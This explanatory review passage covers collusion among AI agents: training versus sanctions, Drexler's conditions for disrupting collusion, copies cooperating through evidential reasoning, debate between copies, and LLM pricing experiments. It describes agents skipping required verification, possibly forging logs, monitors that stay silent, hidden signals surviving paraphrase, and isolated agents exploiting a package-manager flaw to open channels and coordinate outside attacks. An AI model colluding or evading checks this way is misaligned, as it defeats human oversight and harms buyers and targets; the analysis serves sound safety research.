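Sanctions require a monitor that can recognise collusion, agents that respond to penalties, and authority over everyone in the market, which a single developer rarely has. A trained disposition can work where nobody is watching, but outsiders cannot easily verify it, and it may fail in situations that training did not cover. Pierucci and colleagues are right that training alone is a risky safeguard. But the experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not show that sanctions are more dependable, because they compared sanctions with a ban in the prompt and not with trained agents.

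The two approaches also depend on each other. Real agents might forge their logs, so Luo and colleagues suggest signed records of tool use, which someone has to provide while the agents run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in turn propose using warnings and sanctions as feedback for training.

### New partners, new games and further training

PROVE's resistance to collusion does hold when the trained agent's partner is untrained. In Luo and colleagues' test of this pairing, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. The untrained partner still accepted without the log 69% of the time. Much of the collusion in this game therefore seems to come from agents separately deciding to ignore the same rule, with little need for an agreement. The result is weaker evidence about whether a trained agent could resist a partner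 that actively tried to recruit it.

In Cahyono's experiments, untrained newcomers had no such resistance. When a newcomer based on a different model replaced one of the colluders and the original reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, so mixing models was not enough by itself to prevent it. In the pricing experiment, the universalising seller charged slightly more against a self-interested rival than against another universalising seller (1.683 versus 1.639 with the profitability wording), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

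There is less evidence from new games. The PROVE agents almost never colluded when the researchers reworded the rule, or halved or doubled the message limit, while untrained agents colluded in 40% to 52% of episodes. But these are variations on one game, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether the training would help with other checking rules. The GPT-4o sellers were fine-tuned on one kind of game and tested on another, but there were only a few runs, and the explanation for the results is uncertain.

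None of these experiments tested whether resistance to collusion survives further training. The nearest evidence is that OpenAI's trait-trained model resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice fairly well, but that fine-tuning did not involve collusion. There is clear reason to worry about PROVE, because if a developer later trained its agents on the game's original points, accepting without evidence would again earn far more than rejecting. The trained agents still accept without evidence in 5.5% of their verdicts, so reinforcement learning would have examples of the behavior to reinforce. Researchers could measure the risk by continuing to train a PROVE model on the original points and counting the updates until collusion returns.

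## Preventing collusion with diverse models and limited communication

Training and sanctions are meant to change what an agent chooses to do. Developers can also arrange a group of agents so that collusion fails even if some of them are inclined to collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued for this approach in the hardest case, where the systems are far more capable than people. Developers who trust no single system could ask several for plans and others to criticize those plans. Drexler answered the usual objection, that the systems would cooperate to deceive everyone, by arguing that successful collusion depends on circumstances developers can largely control.

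### Six conditions that disrupt collusion

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts that part of the report, lists conditions that tend to make collusion harder:

- There are many actors, so a conspiracy has to recruit and coordinate more of them.
- One defector can ruin the plan. If a single honest critic can expose a faulty proposal, every critic has to join in. Under majority voting, colluders could put up with a few honest ones.
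- The actors are diverse. Systems with different histories find it harder to predict one another, and systems with opposed objectives have less to gain together. An auditor that earns reward for finding errors loses it by keeping quiet.
- Information flows only through a few narrow channels, so the actors struggle to agree on a plan or to find out whether the others are following it.
- Each actor makes a single decision, and the others see little of what it does. Nobody can punish a defector in a later round, and perhaps nobody would know which actor it was.
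- The actors lack shared knowledge of their situation. An actor that doesn't know how many others there are, or what they know, can't count on them to go along.

The opposite conditions make collusion easier. The 2020 pricing study had most of these conditions, with only two Q-learning sellers that ran the same algorithm and observed each other's prices round after round.

Drexler also argues that the conditions that disrupt collusion take little extra effort to create, because developers have other reasons to want them. Several competing systems give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that handles each problem separately, with no memory of earlier ones, in effect makes a series of single decisions. Drexler claims only that developers can avoid collusion, so an example of a badly designed group that colludes doesn't refute the claim.

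How much additional critics help depends on their diversity. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of refusing to collude, and a single refusal exposes the plot. If 20 critics decide independently, the chance that they all collude is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 critics, it falls to about 0.5%. But if the 50 critics are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single critic.

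### Cooperation between copies

Copies may also be able to cooperate without communicating. Suppose two sellers play the earlier two-price game for a single round. They earn 10 each if both charge the high price and 6 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which charging the low price is defecting.

Now suppose the sellers are copies, and each expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability *ρ*. A seller that takes its own choice as evidence about the other's expects to earn

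- 10*ρ* + 2(1 − *ρ*) = 2 + 8*ρ* from the high price
- 6*ρ* + 14(1 − *ρ*) = 14 − 8*ρ* from the low price

The high price is better when *ρ* is above 0.75. For exact copies with the same input, *ρ* is close to 1, so the seller compares 10 with 6 and charges the high price. Philosophers call this reasoning *evidential decision theory*. Under *causal decision theory*, the seller considers only what its choice can cause. Its choice doesn't affect the other seller's price, so the low price earns 4 more whatever the other seller charges.

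Copies of a model that reason evidentially treat their own choice as evidence of what the other copies will choose, so they can collude without messages, memory or threats. Limiting communication and allowing only one decision would not stop them, but giving them different inputs might. For example, a planner and a critic that run on the same weights have different instructions, so each has to work out what the other would do with instructions unlike its own. Developers can also count the answers of several copies as one opinion, and can rerun a copy from a saved state to see whether its answer changes when its apparent partner changes.

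A larger reward for defecting also helps prevent collusion. If the lone defector earned 100 instead of 14, *ρ* would have to exceed 0.96 for the high price to be better. Competition law already rewards defectors. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel, and proposes similar leniency for AI agents. But no reward for a lone defector would work if *ρ* were exactly 1, because neither copy would expect to defect alone.

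The objection also applies to systems that are not copies. Very capable systems might predict each other well enough to cooperate on the same basis. Different training histories would then help only if they made prediction harder. Neither Drexler's argument nor this objection is a proof about such systems. For current models, developers can at least measure how often two of them make the same choice, but frequent agreement doesn't show that either model reasons about the other.

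### Choosing how an agent treats its copies

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) points out that economists usually take an agent's identity as given, while AI developers have to decide where one agent ends and the next begins. Self-driving cars of one make may share software updates and driving data, so one could regard them as many agents or as parts of one. The boundary can also differ by purpose. For instance, the cars might share all their data while each puts its own passengers first. Designers can also, in effect, create a new agent by erasing a system's memory before it serves a new user.

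In Conitzer's example, cooperation between copies is harmless. Two cars of the same make meet on the road, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively. Conitzer finds it plausible that even a selfish car should drive defensively, because the other car runs the same algorithm and is sure to do the same. The same reasoning that makes these cars safer would lead the two sellers to keep their prices high. A designer would want agents to cooperate with their copies only when this doesn't harm anyone else, which is harder to specify than a rule that they always or never cooperate.

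The choice between causal and evidential reasoning also affects what an agent should believe. Conitzer imagines a car whose AI takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the drivers are careful and get into one such situation, while the other half get into two. When the AI takes over, it could put the chance that the driver is careful at 1/3, because careful drivers account for a third of these situations. Or it could put the chance at 1/2, because it expected to take over at least once with either kind of driver and has learned nothing new. Conitzer cites a proof that, in one class of settings, an agent that combines causal reasoning with the first method, or evidential reasoning with the second, avoids bets that are certain to lose money. A developer who changes how an agent reasons about its copies may therefore also have to change how it forms beliefs.

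The designer of a hand-written program can fix its behaviour in advance. How a trained network treats its copies depends on its training, particularly on how training assigns credit. Suppose one network plays both sellers in the single-round game. If a seller charges the high price with probability *p* and its rival does so with probability *q*, the seller earns 6 − 4*p* + 8*q* on average. If training credits each seller's profit only to that seller's own price, *q* counts as fixed. Raising *p* then lowers profit at a rate of 4, so the network learns to charge the low price. If training credits the profit to both prices, because the same weights chose both, *q* equals *p* and the average profit is 6 + 4*p*. Raising *p* then increases profit, so the network learns to charge the high price.

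Both cases have the same rewards and the same network. Scoring a team of copies on its total profit has the same effect as crediting both prices, so ordinary training for teamwork could teach a model to cooperate with its copies. This calculation doesn't show whether a large model would carry that habit over to unrelated tasks.

### What zero-sum training guarantees

Training agents against each other could meet Drexler's condition of opposed objectives. In *debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI, two AIs argue before a judge, and training rewards the winner. The reward is *zero-sum*, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters are often copies of the same model.

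Suppose both debaters know of a serious flaw in a plan, and each can expose it or keep quiet. A debater that exposes the flaw alone gets 1, and the other gets −1. If both do the same, each gets 0. A debater that exposes the flaw with probability *p*, against an opponent that does so with probability *q*, gets *p* − *q* on average. Exposing the flaw therefore always raises a debater's average reward, and no agreement could raise both debaters' rewards. If training credits each debater's reward to its own actions, it will reinforce exposing the flaw whenever the model tries it.

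This guarantee fails if training credits the reward to both copies' actions, because *q* then equals *p* and the average reward is always 0, so training doesn't favour exposure. For the same reason, the average score of copies debating each other is 0 whether they compete fiercely or always keep quiet, so it can't reveal collusion. A model that never tries exposing flaws also can't learn to do so from reward. And if the weights lead both copies to overlook a flaw, it will stay hidden even without collusion.

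The guarantee also covers only the reward, and a trained model may care about something else. Suppose the flawed plan going ahead is worth *b* to each copy, on the same scale as the debate reward. A debater that reasons causally will keep quiet only if *b* is more than 1, because exposing the flaw against a silent opponent earns 1. If the debaters reason evidentially and *ρ* is 0.99, keeping quiet is worth 0.99*b* − 0.01 and exposing the flaw is worth 0.01. Keeping quiet is then better if *b* is more than about 0.02, so even a slight shared interest can outweigh a zero-sum reward when the debaters are near-perfect copies.

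Debates may not be zero-sum in practice either. If a scandal might lead developers to discard both debaters, both gain from preventing it. Opposed rewards are therefore a more convincing safeguard against collusion when the models also differ in other ways.

### Sellers with different patience, data and algorithms

Pricing experiments test whether such differences matter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the market from the 2020 Q-learning study. Most of the sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their instructions gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted sellers a discount factor of 0. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and counted prices as settled once they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

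| Pair of sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 195 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's prices | 151 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with 14 billion parameters | 458 | 21% |
| Patient language model and fixed Q-learner | Never | 2% |
| Patient language model and adapting Q-learner | Never | 8% |

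Two short-sighted sellers charged the competitive price. The result for unequal data fits a simple calculation. In the repeated two-price game, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter undercutting if the rival always notices it. If the rival notices only with probability *d*, the discount factor must be at least 1/(1 + *d*), which is 0.67 when *d* is 0.5 and 0.91 when *d* is 0.1.

A difference in size between the models slowed collusion but hardly reduced it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady, the smaller one gradually learned to follow, and the larger then settled at a price slightly below the smaller one's. Different roles can evidently make it easier for models to settle on a price.

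The pairing with a Q-learner seems to give the strongest support for diversity, but the result should be treated cautiously. When prices never settled, the researchers reported the lower of the two final prices, which makes these pairs look more competitive. The Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner beforehand, but under the paper's exploration schedule it would have made only about 250 random choices, while the table in the 2020 study had 3,375 entries to learn. This Q-learner may never have learned to collude with anything, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about a well-trained one.

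Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers and reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. The next table shows the percentages recalculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price above the competitive level |
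|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price, and four charged about the same markup over the competitive price as two did. With five sellers, prices never settled, so the lowest final price is again 1.51. Adding sellers did eventually weaken collusion, as Drexler's first condition predicts, but less than the published percentages suggest.

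The researchers repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, compared with 36% when one seller was short-sighted and 42% when only one saw the other's prices. Differences between sellers still reduced prices, but even these mixed pairs charged more than the monopoly price. An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect, cutting the two patient sellers' average price to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. That price is well below the competitive level, so the instruction did not produce normal competition.

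### Markets that mix language models

Firms are more likely to differ in which company's model they use. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in the same kind of market, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Every seller had the same instruction to maximise its long-run profit. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 rounds. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

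| Sellers | Average profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

Mixed markets averaged 31% and unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the mix mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. Because Gemini started and stopped at higher prices, markets with Gemini and one other stable model tended to settle at high prices. Lee adds that the earlier sanctions experiment, which used pairs of firms, also found roughly as much collusion between different companies'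 models as between identical ones.

The only market with four different models, one of each, was much more competitive than the average unmixed market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. But one of the four was GPT, and prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The low prices may have come from GPT's instability rather than from diversity. Replacing GPT with a fourth stable model would help separate the two explanations.

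Other sellers gained more than the one that raised prices. In markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small gap gave each DeepSeek seller an extra profit equal to 28% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. The gap persisted because, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it. A regulator that held the highest earner responsible would therefore often blame a seller that had followed a price increase rather than the one that started it.

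These markets tested only part of Drexler's proposal. The sellers ran on different models, but they shared an objective, met repeatedly and saw each other's prices. The results suggest that using several companies' models is a weak safeguard when the other conditions favour collusion. They don't show how well different models with opposed objectives would check each other's work in a single round.

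### What "independent" should mean

A developer who wants independent critics needs a way to tell whether two models are independent, but researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. One option is to require *independent errors*, meaning that one critic missing a flaw doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Suppose five critics each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, all five miss one flaw in 100,000 on average. Now suppose that all five miss the same 1% of flaws, perhaps because they learned from the same text, and that their other errors are independent. Each critic still misses 10% of flaws overall, but all five miss about 1%, a thousand times as many as before. The correlation between any two critics' errors would be only 0.09, so a developer who tested them in pairs might think they were nearly independent.

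Statistical independence also depends on what one knows. Once the weights and inputs are fixed, two copies that draw their random numbers separately give statistically independent answers. However, a developer doesn't know whether those weights lead to collusion. If there is a 10% chance that they do, both copies will collude with 10% probability, whereas two unrelated models with the same individual risk would both collude with 1% probability. A useful definition of independence would therefore have to include uncertainty about what training produced.

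Another option is to require models with different data, architectures and developers. But models from different developers can have overlapping origins. The main seller in the study by Keppo and colleagues was a Qwen model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so two companies' work had shaped it. Idowu and colleagues raise a related problem for sanctions, since a developer could change 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it as a new one. We can't tell from a count of changed parameters or a list of data sources whether two models would make the same decision in a rare but important situation.

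Collusion between copies suggests a stricter requirement, that an agent should be unable to infer anything about the other agent's choice from its own. This is closest to the condition Drexler's argument relies on, but whether it is met depends on what each agent believes about the other, which developers can't yet measure reliably.

### Defining collusion and changing the game

Collusion also needs a definition that covers more than prices. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues proposed one for *partially observable stochastic games*, in which several agents act over many steps, each agent sees only part of the situation and has its own reward, and chance can affect what happens. Most interactions between AI agents fit this description. Idowu and colleagues note that definitions of collusion usually involve an advantage for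 the actors at the expense of others.

One can express that idea by comparing what the agents do, *π*, with a baseline, *π*₀, such as competitive behaviour. If *u*ᵢ is the expected reward of agent *i* and *v* is the victim's expected welfare, a group colludes when

*u*ᵢ(*π*) > *u*ᵢ(*π*₀) for every member *i*, and *v*(*π*) < *v*(*π*₀)

Two copies that both charge the high price in a single round meet this test, since each earns 10 instead of 6 and buyers pay more. They would not count under the definition in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which also requires a scheme that punishes deviation. That requirement fits the Q-learning sellers but excludes cooperation between copies.

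Requiring joint benefit also excludes some serious harm. In Lee's market of four GPT sellers, prices were so high that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition, and buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. A regulator concerned with buyers would therefore need to look for pricing failures like this as well as collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) instead compares the joint result of agents that are supposed to work as a team with the best possible one. A shortfall can reveal a subgroup that serves itself at the team's expense. In its tests, agents often wrote messages planning to collude but didn't act on the plan.

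Secrecy is another possible criterion. A commenter on the post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* defines collusion as a secret agreement. Under this definition, agents that openly share a coding task are cooperating, while agents that hide their message board are colluding. The definition works well for a monitor that secretly agrees not to report another agent, but badly for pricing algorithms, which can keep prices high openly and without any agreement.

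Foxabbott and colleagues also studied ways to reduce collusion by changing the game, and gave theoretical and experimental results for three such interventions. A game is defined by who takes part, what each agent can observe, which actions it can take, the results of those actions, and the rewards it receives, any of which an intervention could change. Of Drexler's conditions, adding critics changes who takes part, narrowing communication channels changes what agents observe, and giving agents opposing objectives changes their rewards. A Foresight Institute working group with Lewis Hammond, one of the paper's co-authors, also examined features of games that make collusion easier or harder, such as private communication channels.

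### What limits on communication cost

Limiting information is an established way to fight human cartels. Idowu and colleagues give the example of sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond. In another case, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. But Idowu and colleagues also note that openness helps expose corruption, and that strict measures against coordination can make AI agents so cautious that they stop cooperating in useful ways.

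Agents that check each other's work need evidence, which usually has to come from the agent they are checking. In the game used to train PROVE, the limit on message length helped cause the collusion, and removing the limit worked better than penalties.

Hiding prices also has drawbacks. Keppo and colleagues found that sellers with unequal data charged less, so they suggest limiting firms' access to their competitors' data. But hiding prices prevents the counterfactual learning that lowered prices in Asker and colleagues' study, and it could lead sellers to overcharge by mistake, as Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers did.

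Limits on communication are also hard to enforce on capable agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how supposedly isolated agents in the incident involving Hugging Face used a flaw in a package manager (a tool for installing software) to build their own communication channels. The agents then coordinated attacks on outside systems through these channels. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary-looking text, and paraphrasing their messages with another program doesn't always remove the signals.

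Restricting the kind of messages agents exchange may interfere less with the agents' work than restricting the amount. A checking agent could receive the complete log of another agent's tool calls but no free text from it. The checking agent would still have the evidence it needs, and the agents would lose the easiest way to make a deal. The other agent could still send some signals through the search terms and file names it chose, since these appear in the log.
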